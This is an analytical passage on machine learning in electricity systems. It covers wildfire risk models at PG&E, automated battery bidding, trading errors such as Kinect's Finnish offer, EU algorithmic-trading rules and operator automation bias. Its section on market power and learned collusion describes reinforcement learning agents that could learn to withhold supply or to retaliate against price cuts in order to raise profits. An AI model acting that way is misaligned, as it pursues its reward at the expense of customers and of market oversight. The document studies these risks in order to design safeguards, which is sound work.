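### What reviewers and regulators found at PG&E

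PG&E hired the consultancy E3 to review an earlier version of its model, which used a machine learning method called MaxEnt. In *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model*, Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues (2021) found that the model predicted fires better than the regression it replaced, but they criticised the documentation and wanted PG&E to compare MaxEnt with other methods. When they asked how the model had changed PG&E's choice of projects, the company described its internal meetings but had no before-and-after record, so nobody can tell whether the more accurate model led to better decisions.

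PG&E gave the reviewers more documentation and promised to cover more types of equipment, which it later did. It tested several methods for each of its new equipment models. It kept MaxEnt for trees because utilities record a fallen tree only if it hits their equipment, and MaxEnt can learn from known failures alone.

Rankings can also change greatly between versions. The Dixie Fire, the second-largest in California's history, started in July 2021 near a PG&E line with a tree leaning on it. PG&E told a federal judge that the area ranked 1,650th of 3,205 for equipment-related fire risk, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E ordered to explain why it didn't cut power before Dixie Fire*. That ranking used old criteria. The judge, who had learned elsewhere that the line ranked 11th of about 3,300, called PG&E's statement misleading.

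The higher rank probably came from the new model, which would mean the model had identified a dangerous line. But the model was designed for long-term planning, not for deciding when to cut power. According to Insurance Journal (2021), PG&E told the judge that faster automatic shut-off settings, introduced after the fire began, would have cut power to the line. Those settings are a conventional form of protection and don't use machine learning.

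Energy Safety, the state office that reviews utilities' wildfire plans, later objected that PG&E's plan for 2026–2028 did not properly represent how it prioritised projects. PG&E replied with a revised table that ranked line segments by risk per mile. Ranking by total risk would put a ten-mile segment with a risk of 50 above a one-mile segment with a risk of 20, even though the longer segment has only a quarter of the risk per mile. If the budget covers only a few miles of work, the short segment should come first. Energy Safety (2026) approved the plan in February.

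### Precautionary shut-offs

Utilities use separate models to decide whether to cut the power on a dangerous day. These models combine live measurements with short-term weather forecasts. Meteorologists, fire agencies and field crews also advise the utilities. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board recommended no changes to these models.

A fire costs far more than a needless shut-off. Suppose a shut-off costs \$2 million, including the harm to people who rely on electrical medical equipment, and a fire costs \$2 billion on average. By the same cost reasoning as for demand forecasts, the utility should cut the power whenever the chance of a fire exceeds 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 shut-offs would be needless, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't show that the model is bad. If the average fire costs \$10 billion instead, the threshold falls to 0.02%.

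Even a well-chosen threshold can give too little notice. In July 2026, an unusual wind pattern met PG&E's minimum conditions for a shut-off only shortly before the utility had to cut the power. PG&E (2026) attributed the short notice to rapid changes in the weather models' output and did not mention a fault in its own risk models.

### When acting on a prediction removes the evidence

A utility that acts on these predictions changes the data for its next model. In the earlier example, suppose it replaces all 575 flagged transformers. This prevents the 80 failures the model correctly predicted, so the only failures that year are the 20 it missed. In a simple evaluation, all 575 alarms would look false and the model would appear to have caught no failures. If the utility retrains the model without recording the replacements, the model may learn that old, overloaded transformers are safe.

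Shut-offs have the same effect, because a line without power cannot start a fire. PG&E recovers some of the missing evidence by inspecting lines after a shut-off and adding any damage it finds to the training data as failures, though not all of that damage would have started a fire.

PG&E also adjusts its data for the faster shut-off settings, which prevent fires but cause more outages. If $f$ is the share of fire-season days with the settings switched on, and $\alpha$ the fractional change they cause in the number of events, then

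$$N_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{N_{\text{observed}}}{1+f\alpha}$$

Suppose the settings prevent 70% of fires ($\alpha=-0.7$), are on for 15% of days, and PG&E records 10 fires. The formula gives an estimate of 11.2 fires without the settings. But this estimate is based on fires being equally likely every day, while PG&E switches the settings on when the danger is high. If half of all fires would have happened on those days, the true figure is 15.4. PG&E says the correction has had a minor effect so far because it applies only to the 2021 and 2022 seasons, but expects the effect to grow.

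Uneven records cause a similar bias. Suppose two districts each have 100 failures, but one records 90 and the other 50. A model trained on these records will rate the first district almost twice as risky, and the utility may spend money there that the second district needs just as much. PG&E leaves out events without a recorded location, so districts with poor location data may look safer than they are. It also found that a notable share of failed fuses first appeared on its equipment map in the year they failed, so a model could wrongly associate recent map entries with higher risk.

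These problems also make it hard to tell whether prevention works. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2025) found fewer fires started by utility equipment in California's high-threat areas but no strong trend overall. Overlapping safety measures, changing weather and inconsistent reporting made it hard to tell what caused the decline.

A utility can leave a random sample of flagged devices in service and count the failures if the devices are cheap and unlikely to start a fire. If it left 50 of the 575 flagged transformers in place, it should expect about seven to fail. It can't run that experiment with a power line on a day of extreme fire danger, so inspecting the line after a shut-off is the closest substitute.

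## Automated bidding in electricity markets

Owners of power plants and batteries increasingly use software to decide what to offer in the wholesale market and at what price, and to submit the bids. The software is meant to make money for the owner, so market rules have to make it profitable to bid in ways that help the grid.

### How a battery's software decides

A battery earns money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Its software starts with a price forecast, which may come from a learned model with inputs such as expected demand, wind and solar output, fuel costs and recent prices. An optimisation program then chooses how much energy to buy ($b_t$) and sell ($s_t$) in each interval. A simple version maximises

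$$\sum_t \left[\hat{\pi}_t\,(s_t-b_t)-k\,s_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_{t+1}=E_t+\eta\,b_t-s_t,\qquad 0\le E_t\le E^{\max}$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_t$ is the forecast price, $k$ is the cost of wear per megawatt-hour, $\eta$ is the share of purchased energy that the battery can later deliver, and $E_t$ is the energy it can still deliver. The battery's maximum power also limits each purchase and sale.

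A 200 MW battery that can run at full power for one hour and has a round-trip efficiency of 85% needs about 235 MWh of charging energy to deliver 200 MWh. If its operator buys at \$20/MWh and sells at \$80/MWh, the operator pays \$4,706, receives \$16,000 and earns about \$11,300 before the cost of battery wear.

The software then turns the plan into bids, which usually state a price as well as a quantity. The lowest price at which the battery should sell is the expected earnings from keeping the energy for later, plus the cost of wear. Some developers train a reinforcement learning agent to choose bids directly, with profit as the reward, instead of using a separate forecast and plan.

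Suppose the battery sells all its energy at 6 p.m. and a shortage begins at 8 p.m. During the shortage, the same energy would have sold for \$5,000 per MWh, or \$1 million in total. At 250 homes per megawatt, it would also have powered about 50,000 homes for an hour.

Even a small chance of such a shortage makes waiting worthwhile. If the price at 8 p.m. is normally \$60, a battery that waits earns \$20 less per MWh on an ordinary evening and \$4,920 more in a shortage. Waiting is more profitable on average whenever the chance of a shortage is above about 0.4%. At 1%, the average price at 8 p.m. is \$109.40, compared with \$80 at 6 p.m.

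A price forecast can score well and still lead the bidding software to sell too early. A model trained on absolute error predicts the median price, which is \$60 however high the price goes in a shortage. Over 100 such evenings, selling at six earns an extra \$396,000 on the 99 ordinary evenings and loses \$984,000 on the one with a shortage. In this case, profit was the right objective for the battery, but the forecast was trained on the wrong target. A model trained on squared error would predict the average price, but only if its data included enough shortages. A buyer who tests bidding software on a period without a shortage will prefer the version that sells early.

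### When profit and reliability diverge

In this example, waiting is best for both the owner and the grid. A price cap can change that. If the market limits prices to \$1,000, a 1% chance of a shortage raises the average price at 8 p.m. to only \$69.40, and the owner earns more by selling at 6 p.m. The owner then has too little reason to prevent a blackout, even though it would harm customers just as much as before.

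Market power, the ability of one seller to move the price, creates the opposite problem. Suppose the battery is full at 8 p.m. and the grid needs all of its 200 MWh. If the owner offers everything, the price is \$100 per MWh and the battery earns \$20,000. If the owner withholds 50 MWh, some customers lose power, the price rises to \$5,000 per MWh, and the remaining 150 MWh earn \$750,000. A reinforcement learning agent could discover this strategy by trial and error in a simulator where its bids affect the price, even if nobody intended it. Its reward would leave out the harm to customers, as a network controller's does when it has no penalty for the next line failure.

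Bidders that use similar software can also cause trouble even when none of them has market power. If 15 owners of 200 MW batteries buy the same price forecast, all of them may sell at 6 p.m. and run out by 8 p.m., leaving the grid without 3,000 MW of supply. Each program may have been designed as if its own battery were too small to affect the market.

Scarcity pricing is one of several market rules that better align profit with reliability. It raises the price as reserves run low, before any customer loses power, which rewards battery operators who have kept some charge. It also makes withholding supply more profitable, so a market monitor must be able to cap the offers of any seller whose supply the grid cannot do without.

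Markets can also pay batteries to stay charged. In the example, a reserve payment of more than \$20 per megawatt would cover what the battery loses by waiting on an ordinary evening. Since December 2025, ERCOT has run a market that schedules energy and reserves together, which lets it compare the two uses of a battery every five minutes. The rules must also require batteries to hold enough charge to deliver the reserves they sell. A 200 MW battery with 50 MWh left can run at full power for only 15 minutes, so it should not be allowed to sell 200 MW of a reserve that has to last an hour.

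These rules still depend on the owner's software predicting the shortage. Grid operators therefore need their own estimates of how much energy the batteries hold, and ERCOT already runs charge forecasts that can be used for this. ERCOT also lists predicting when batteries will charge and discharge as a possible future use of machine learning.

### The Finnish sell offer

In the most expensive documented bidding error of recent years, the trading company Kinect Energy meant to buy electricity for delivery in Finland on November 24, 2023, but instead offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW in every hour of the day. Finland's wind turbines together produced a little under 6,000 MW at most that winter. According to Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?*, Kinect told the Finnish regulator that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's output forecast by 1,000, and that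 a stand-in for the usual trader had submitted the offer without knowing about the error.

The offer went into the day-ahead auction on the Nord Pool exchange and displaced plants that would otherwise have run. According to Argus Media's *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023), the average price for the day fell to −€203.40 per MWh, and for ten hours it was −€500, the lowest the auction allows. At those prices, Kinect had in effect agreed to pay others about €28 million to take electricity it did not have.

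The grid's schedule now included a large amount of power that did not exist. Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, warned in *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices* (2023) that the price no longer guided production and consumption correctly. Customers still responded to it, and Finnish consumption that Friday was the highest so far that year. Fingrid asked companies to trade again in the intraday market, which runs after the day-ahead auction, so that the displaced plants would return. Kinect bought back almost all the power it had oversold, and Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) reported that producers had responded as the operator had hoped. Suomenmaa put Kinect's loss at about €50 million.

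People caused this failure, and no check stopped them. Energy Connects' *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023) reports that Kinect at first called it an "internal system error", which could easily have led someone to list it as a software failure. The regulator removed the exact origin of the mistake from the published explanation as a business secret. An industry director wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts, which would fit a factor of 1,000. A learned model may have produced the original wind forecast, but that multiplication would have made even a perfect forecast useless.

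Norway's energy regulator, NVE-RME, closed its inquiry into the power exchange Nord Pool with *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024). It found that Nord Pool had not broken its obligations but asked it to keep strengthening its measures against such errors. *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), from ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, lists the Finnish regulator's December 2025 decision against Kinect as concerning a breach of the ban on market manipulation, with a proposed fine before the Market Court. Energy Trading Regulation's *REMIT Fine in Finland* puts the fine at €9.25 million in what appears to be the same case, although it does not name the company. It also describes an emerging practice of treating erroneous orders as potential manipulation, so lack of intent may not protect a company that automates its bidding.

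### The Hornsdale battery

A battery can also offer a service that its equipment cannot deliver. The Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia sold the grid operator, AEMO, a service that responds automatically when frequency leaves its normal range. A setting called droop determines how strongly the battery responds. For a 100 MW battery and a normal range that ends at 49.85 Hz, the response to a lower frequency $f$ is

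$$\Delta P = 100\times\frac{49.85-f}{50\,d}$$

where $d$ is the droop. Hornsdale had agreed on a droop of 1.7%, which gives 41 MW at 49.5 Hz. On July 23, 2019, Tesla, which helped to operate the battery, updated its firmware, and the update changed the droop to 3.7%. The same fall in frequency would now produce only 19 MW, or 46% of what Hornsdale was offering.

Nobody noticed for almost four months that the update had changed the battery's frequency settings. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (2022), the owner had not recognised the risk of such a change and so did not test the battery after the update. Its compliance programme analysed the battery's response only after significant disturbances. On October 9, a power station in Queensland failed, and Hornsdale's response fell short. AEMO analysed the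 event and told the owner on November 12, and Tesla corrected the setting two days later.

By then the battery had failed to provide the required capability for 185,738 dispatch instructions. The owner had received A\$6.4 million for the services during that period and later repaid A\$3.4 million, a share that roughly matched the share of the response the battery had failed to provide. In a case brought by the Australian Energy Regulator, the court also imposed a penalty of A\$900,000. Both sides agreed that the breaches were inadvertent and had caused no actual loss.

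This was a configuration fault, and the judgment attributes all the breaches to the firmware update. It matters to buyers of learned bidding software because payment for standing by doesn't show whether the equipment works. An agent rewarded with market revenue would have received its full reward for 78 days before the Queensland failure tested the battery. The owner's new procedures include checks after firmware updates, an automatic alarm and at least one frequency response check each week when there has been no major disturbance.

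### Bots in Spain and a shared bidder in Denmark

Spain's regulator, CNMC, sanctioned three companies in 2024 for using bots to gain an advantage in the intraday market in 2022 and early 2023. The decisions were open to appeal. According to ACER, the bots sent the exchange large numbers of orders, most of which were allegedly not genuine and did not meet the minimum requirements for validation. The aim was to slow down the exchange's computers so that the companies' real sell orders would be first in the queue when new capacity on the lines to France became available, and would match the most profitable buy orders.

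In the regulator's account, people chose the strategy and bots carried it out, with no mention of a learned model. The strategy was worthwhile because the market's queue was first come, first served. In March 2023, Spain changed the rule to put the best price first, which greatly reduced the value of arriving early.

In November 2025, a Danish court found that the trading firm Effekthandel and five heat and power plants had illegally coordinated their bids in reserve auctions, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Maritime and Commercial High Court* (2025). The plants had let Effekthandel set their bid prices, and the coordination made reserves more expensive. DK Havenergi reported that they later decided to accept the judgment, with fines 98.5% lower than the authorities had originally sought.

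Neither account mentions bidding software. But if several battery owners have one optimisation company bid for them, that company is in the same position as Effekthandel. Owners should ask whether the company maximises each client's profit separately and whether one client's plans influence another's bids.

### Learning to keep prices high without agreement

Software might also keep prices high without any agreement or shared vendor. Suppose two plants compete in an hourly auction for 100 MW, and either could supply all of it at a cost of \$20 per MWh. If both offer at \$60 and split the sale, each makes a profit of \$2,000. A plant that lowers its offer to \$59 sells the full 100 MW and makes \$3,900. In a single auction, each plant has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to \$20.

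Undercutting can lose money when the auction is repeated. If it sets off a price war that wipes out both plants' profits for the next three hours, the plant that started it gains \$1,900 once and then loses \$6,000, so both plants do better by staying at \$60.

Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, can arrive at such behaviour without instructions to do so. The agent keeps a table of the long-run profit $Q(s,a)$ that it expects from making offer $a$ in situation $s$. After each auction it updates the entry it used:

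$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the weight on future profit. If the situation includes the rival's last offer, the agent can learn to answer a low offer with another low one. If $\gamma$ is zero, future losses carry no weight, so the prospect of a price war does not deter the agent from undercutting its rival.

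*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration of collusion between pricing programs, in a simulated market for ordinary goods. Q-learning programs competing in this market settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back.

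In *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets* (2007), Tellidou and Bakirtzis reported tacit collusion among simulated generators that learned how to bid. Abada and Lambin found in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) that simulated batteries also learned to trade in a way that looked collusive, though their algorithms knew only past prices and their own profits.

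Abada and Lambin traced the high prices to poor exploration: the algorithms stopped trying alternatives before they had learned how profitable competition would be. If incomplete learning is the cause, more capable algorithms should compete harder, but if the cause is learned retaliation, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, they may sustain high prices more easily.

Critics doubt that the simulation results carry over to real markets. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined the Q-learning method in *Artificial Collusion* and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Such programs can need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and 500,000 rounds of an hourly auction would take 57 years. A developer could train the software in a simulator first, but the behaviour it learned would then have to persist against rivals that use different software. Demand, fuel prices and the set of available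 plants also change constantly on a real grid, which makes it harder to distinguish a rival's undercutting from an ordinary fall in price.

In electricity simulations, market power can also look like collusion. If demand in the two-plant example is 150 MW and each plant can produce only 100, the grid needs at least 50 MW from each. One plant can offer at a price cap of \$1,000, sell 50 MW and earn \$49,000, even if its rival offers at cost. It can do this without the rival's cooperation or the threat of a price war. To test for collusion convincingly, researchers therefore have to compare the learned prices with what a selfish bidder would charge in a single auction, as well as with the cost of production. They should also force one agent to undercut the others and record whether the others retaliate.

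No regulator or court seems to have established that learning algorithms colluded in an electricity market. This is only weak evidence that none has, because European regulators do not yet receive data showing which algorithm placed an order. The closest evidence of collusion from a real energy market concerns petrol. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred from changes in pricing patterns which German filling stations had adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors, and where there were just two stations, only when both had adopted the software.

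Electricity markets have some features that would help collusion, such as frequent auctions and local areas with few sellers. But market monitors can see individual offers, which gives them a better chance of spotting collusion than in most industries.

### Checking bids and prices

The simplest protection is to check each bid before it leaves the company. Kinect's offer of 5,787 MW was about 1,000 times what a wind farm producing 6 MW could have supplied, so a limit based on the farm's installed capacity would have stopped it. The limit should not depend on the forecast, since a forecast error could otherwise raise the limit too. The software should block any bid above the limit until a second person approves it, because a stand-in trader may click past a warning. For a battery, the software should compare each offer with the remaining charge and the response measured in the latest test.

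An exchange can run similar checks, but it knows less about each company's plants and contracts. It could compare the size of an offer with the company's past volumes, at the risk of delaying a genuine trade in an emergency. Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice Report* (2026) includes a new section on erroneous orders.

Checks on prices after the auction catch different errors. In 2025, ERCOT was developing a price-anomaly tool that analyses dispatch inputs together with the resulting prices. It combines learned models, including XGBoost and neural networks, with statistical tests such as the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value is from the average. If prices average \$40 with a standard deviation of \$30, a price of \$400 has a z-score of 12.

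That price may still be correct if the grid is short of power. The tool needs the dispatch inputs to tell a real shortage from one that appears only because of a faulty input, such as the 3,000 MW jump in ERCOT's demand forecast in October 2025. ERCOT reported faster diagnosis of the causes in early results. Anyone evaluating the tool should check how ERCOT labelled its training data, because the existing rules miss some anomalies for months, and a model trained on those records may learn to treat them as normal.

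Market monitors look for offers that are too high for the seller's costs. They can estimate a gas plant's costs from the price of fuel, but a battery's main cost is the later sale it gives up, which depends on a forecast. In the earlier example, an offer of \$109 at 6 p.m. is reasonable if the chance of a shortage is 1%, and an offer of \$554 is reasonable if it is 10%. An owner could therefore withhold energy and blame a pessimistic forecast. If the owner has to keep the forecasts behind each bid, monitors can test that defence, because over a year they can spot a program that expects shortages ten times as often as they occur.

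### The European reporting duty

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) revised REMIT, the European Union's rules against manipulation in wholesale energy markets, and added duties for companies that use algorithmic trading. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program sets the timing, price or quantity of an order, or manages the order afterwards, with little or no human intervention. The definition covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as neural networks, but excludes software that only passes orders on to an exchange.

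Under Article 5a, these companies must test and monitor their systems, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and prepare for system failures. They must also notify ACER and their national regulator, which may ask for a description of the trading strategy, its parameters and its risk controls. The law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Are you ready for REMIT II?* that the risk of erroneous algorithmic orders was a key reason for the new duties, although the cases it discussed appeared to involve human traders.

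Compliance with the duty to notify looks poor. ACER found that only 671 of 21,169 registered companies, about 3%, had declared that they used algorithmic trading. Yet automated systems accounted for 70% of the volume traded on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. The two figures are compatible, since a few large traders could produce much of that volume, but ACER considers the number of declarations low and has reminded companies of their obligation.

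From October 29, 2027, transaction reports to ACER will include a code identifying the algorithm behind each order, which will make it much easier to trace a run of strange bids to one program. The code will not show how the program works or whether it learned its strategy, so regulators will still need the descriptions and test records that companies hold. The code would also be more useful against coordinated bidding if regulators could tell when competing companies use the same vendor's software.

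Regulators are also automating their own work. In August, ACER (2026) described how it was adapting its surveillance to algorithmic trading. At the time, 453 possible breaches of all kinds were under review. Its systems generate far more alerts than that, but it sent national regulators only 25 notifications of suspicious behaviour in the year to March 2026. A learned model could help staff decide which alerts to read first, but one trained only on cases that regulators have already pursued will be least reliable for forms of manipulation that nobody has caught before.

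## How operators use and misuse machine recommendations

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to check a forecast, switching plan or bid before it takes effect. That person may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both errors are forms of automation bias, but they need different remedies. A confidence score next to a recommendation might stop someone from following bad advice, but it cannot help when there is no recommendation. Staff can also lose the knowledge they need to take over when the machine stops, even if every recommendation was right and they were right to accept it.

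### From checking to pressing the button

NERC, the North American reliability body, has described how control room operators can gradually stop checking a tool's advice. At first, an operator works out an answer and compares it with the tool's. After a few hundred matches, this seems like wasted effort, so the operator only glances at the recommendation to see whether it looks reasonable. Eventually the operator approves it without looking. This decline is hard to stop because each step is a sensible response to the tool having been right. In a NERC survey, only 53% of respondents agreed that they would know when a tool was giving a bad answer.

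Telling operators to be more vigilant can backfire. Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, one in 500 is wrong, and a thorough check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours a shift and find, on average, one mistake every two and a half shifts. Operators who have other work to do will shorten every check, including those on wrong recommendations, or neglect the rest of the network, while their managers believe they have a safeguard. Some operators may also reject more recommendations just to show that they are alert, and most of those they reject will be good.

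### The blackout of August 14, 2003

Operators can miss problems that a machine does not flag. The main precedent is the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario, which cut off 61,800 MW of demand in an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to Ohio and the control room of the utility FirstEnergy.

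FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. while processing an alarm. The program, part of an energy management system (EMS) installed in 1995, did not use machine learning. It compared equipment readings with fixed limits and expected switch positions. The EMS had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program, so alarms in the control room stopped without warning.

At 2:41 p.m. the server running the program failed, and the EMS moved everything, including the stalled program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer support staff received automatic pages about both failures but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m., saw that all the expected processes were running, and believed they had fixed the problem. No alarms were coming in, but the support staff did not ask the control room operators about them.

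Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major lines touched overgrown trees and tripped, although they were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. Neighbouring grid companies, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own field staff phoned with signs of trouble. At 2:32 p.m., the neighbouring utility AEP had reported that a line between it and FirstEnergy had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because the company's alarm system, which was broken, showed no sign of the fault.

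The control room first told computer support about the missing alarms at 3:42 p.m., 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. (NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the delay at more than 90 minutes.) The cascade began at about 4:06 p.m.

MISO, which was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's network, could not monitor it properly either. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs of MISO's state estimator to fix a fault and forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch. A colleague restored them at about 2:40 p.m., but the program still could not find a solution because it was treating a tripped line as in service. It was not fully working again until 4:04 p.m.

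Automation bias explains only part of the August 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall near its power lines, and it did not routinely study what the next failure would do to its grid. It ran no such study after losing a 597 MW power plant at 1:31 p.m., when its alarms still worked.

Several of these failures could happen with a machine learning tool. Staff may assume the grid is safe because the tool hasn't issued a warning, and a backup that runs the same model on the same data will make the same mistake. Support staff may also confirm that a program is running without checking whether its output makes sense.

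FirstEnergy's alarm program had stopped completely, which is easy to detect. If a control room normally gets six alarms an hour at random times, the chance of getting none in 88 minutes is $e^{-8.8}$, or about 1 in 6,600. Real alarms come in clusters, so the true chance is higher, but a simple timer or a test message every minute would still have exposed the fault. A learned model that screens for dangerous outages can fail in a way that is harder to detect, because it can answer every test message on time and flag plenty of ordinary problems while missing the one kind of outage absent from its training data.

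FirstEnergy's staff could also have looked up the state of each line, because most of the energy management system still collected valid measurements. Staff who use a learned risk score may have no such measurement to compare it with unless they run a conventional study.

### Trials with grid operators

Few trials have tested machine learning tools with grid staff, and those have been small. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test, in a realistic control room at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, of a neural network that recommends ways to fix N-1 violations. The only participant, an engineer with real-time control room experience, solved each of six scenarios with and without the tool, on different days.

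The participant mostly disregarded the tool's advice. This was partly because the tool identified places by number, while operators know substations by name, and partly because its recommendations often departed from normal operating practice. Performance was about the same with or without the tool, and mental workload, estimated from heart rate, rose slightly earlier with it. One person's results cannot establish how operators in general behave, but they show that a tool can fail in use for reasons other than inaccuracy.

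*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports a later PNNL experiment with several operations engineers and a 118-node test network. Each solution received a penalty for the cost and risk of the actions taken. People working with the tool did better than the tool alone in 83% of scenarios. They matched or beat people working without it in 57% and did worse in the other 43%.

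The best European evidence comes from TenneT, whose GridOptions tool suggests switching plans for the next day. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room test with all eight of the tool's users, all senior operators. Each did 11 small tasks, and the group scored 90 out of 100 for completing them, but trust was moderate, at 69.

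The tool shows evidence for and against several plans, and its developers expect this to make operators less likely to rely on it too much or too little. This trial could not test that because it included no case in which the tool gave poor advice. Operators in the trial sometimes skipped the last step, looking at the substation drawing, because they already knew which switches to change. This probably reflects expertise, but a log of mouse clicks would look the same if operators had become lax about checking.

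European researchers are preparing broader tests. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes an EU project covering electricity, railways and air traffic. The project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with protocols for measuring trust and workload. It also has programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures, which would be well suited to producing wrong advice and testing which operators follow it.

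### What pilots did with bad advice

The best controlled test of how trained professionals respond to wrong advice comes from aviation. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) describes a flight simulator study of 32 airline pilots, divided into four groups of eight. In the key scenario, Hamburg airport closed an hour before landing and the pilot had to choose another. The software recommended Hanover, a sensible choice except that many other flights bound for Hamburg would also try to land there. The software did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it ignored anything missing from its table.

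One pilot in eight chose Hanover without considering traffic when there was no recommendation, compared with six in eight when there was one. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The software used a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning, but pilots were no more able to trace how it reached its recommendation than they would be with a neural network.

A grid operator could face a similar choice. Elia's switching tool does not test short-circuit currents, so it could recommend a plan that clears every overload but is still unsafe. Staff who know about this gap may still overlook it, as the pilots did.

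Experiments in simulated chemical plants point to the third problem, loss of knowledge. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a design in which half the participants got a panel that showed, before any alarm sounded, the cause of a predicted failure and the steps to take. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports that such support improved performance and reduced workload in a simulated control room. But it also found that people's awareness of the plant, which neither measure captures, may fall as they come to depend on the guidance.

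Forecasting carries the same risk. Hydro-Québec's reported 95% cut in manual intervention saves labour, but it also gives staff far less practice at correcting forecasts.

### Ignoring good advice and overcorrecting forecasts

Operators are sometimes right to reject a tool's advice. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's operators scheduled extra capacity because they knew the demand forecast was uncertain. But people who distrust a tool for superficial reasons, such as unfamiliar place names, will also reject its good advice, and the organisation will have paid for a tool that nobody uses.

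Manual changes to a forecast can do harm even when staff have real insight. Let $e$ be the miss of the raw forecast (actual demand minus forecast) and $a$ the adjustment that staff make. The adjustment changes the average squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}[(e-a)^2]-\mathbb{E}[e^2]=\mathbb{E}[a^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[ea]$$

Manual adjustments to a machine forecast reduce its error only if they are correlated strongly enough with the forecast's misses to make up for their size. Suppose the misses and adjustments both average zero, the misses have a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, and the correlation between the two is 0.2, meaning staff have some skill but not much. Adjustments with a standard deviation of 600 MW then reduce the root-mean-square error from 2,000 MW to about 1,970 MW. If staff scale up the same adjustments to a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, the error rises to about 2,050 MW. The error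 is lowest when the adjustments have a standard deviation of 400 MW.

During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's staff improved Friday's forecast by hand but misjudged Saturday's. A manager who keeps both the raw and the adjusted forecasts can calculate whether adjustments help overall, and whether smaller ones would help more. Storms should be assessed separately, since adjustments may not improve forecasts on ordinary days but improve them greatly during storms.

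### Counting right and wrong acceptances separately

The share of recommendations that staff accept is a poor measure of how well they use a tool. Take two operators who each receive 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 171 of 180 (95%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 90% |
| Operator B | 162 of 180 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90% |

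A trial in which the tool is always right cannot distinguish an operator who catches more than half of its mistakes from one who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, and whose checks therefore add nothing. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports this flaw in its first phase, where agreeing with the AI was the same as doing the task well. In the second phase, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, which made it possible to test whether people noticed that it was failing and worked out when.

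Accepting wrong advice does not prove that the advice misled anyone, since some people would have made the same mistake unaided, as one of Zhang's eight unadvised pilots did. Recording each person's answer before and after the advice separates the two. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on drones, uses two measures of this kind:

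$$\text{AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose Operator B's first answer was right in 15 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, and B kept it in only two of those 15. B's self-reliance is then 2 in 15, or 13%. The advice misled B in the other 13. In the remaining five cases, B's first answer was already wrong and the advice matched it.

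Someone also has to decide which recommendations were right. Outcomes are a poor guide because risky plans usually work. Engineers can instead rerun the N-1 study with the information available at the time and mark any plan that broke a limit as wrong. They should also list the problems the tool never flagged and count how many of these the staff found, because counts of accepted recommendations leave them out.

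### Explanations, confidence scores and judging first

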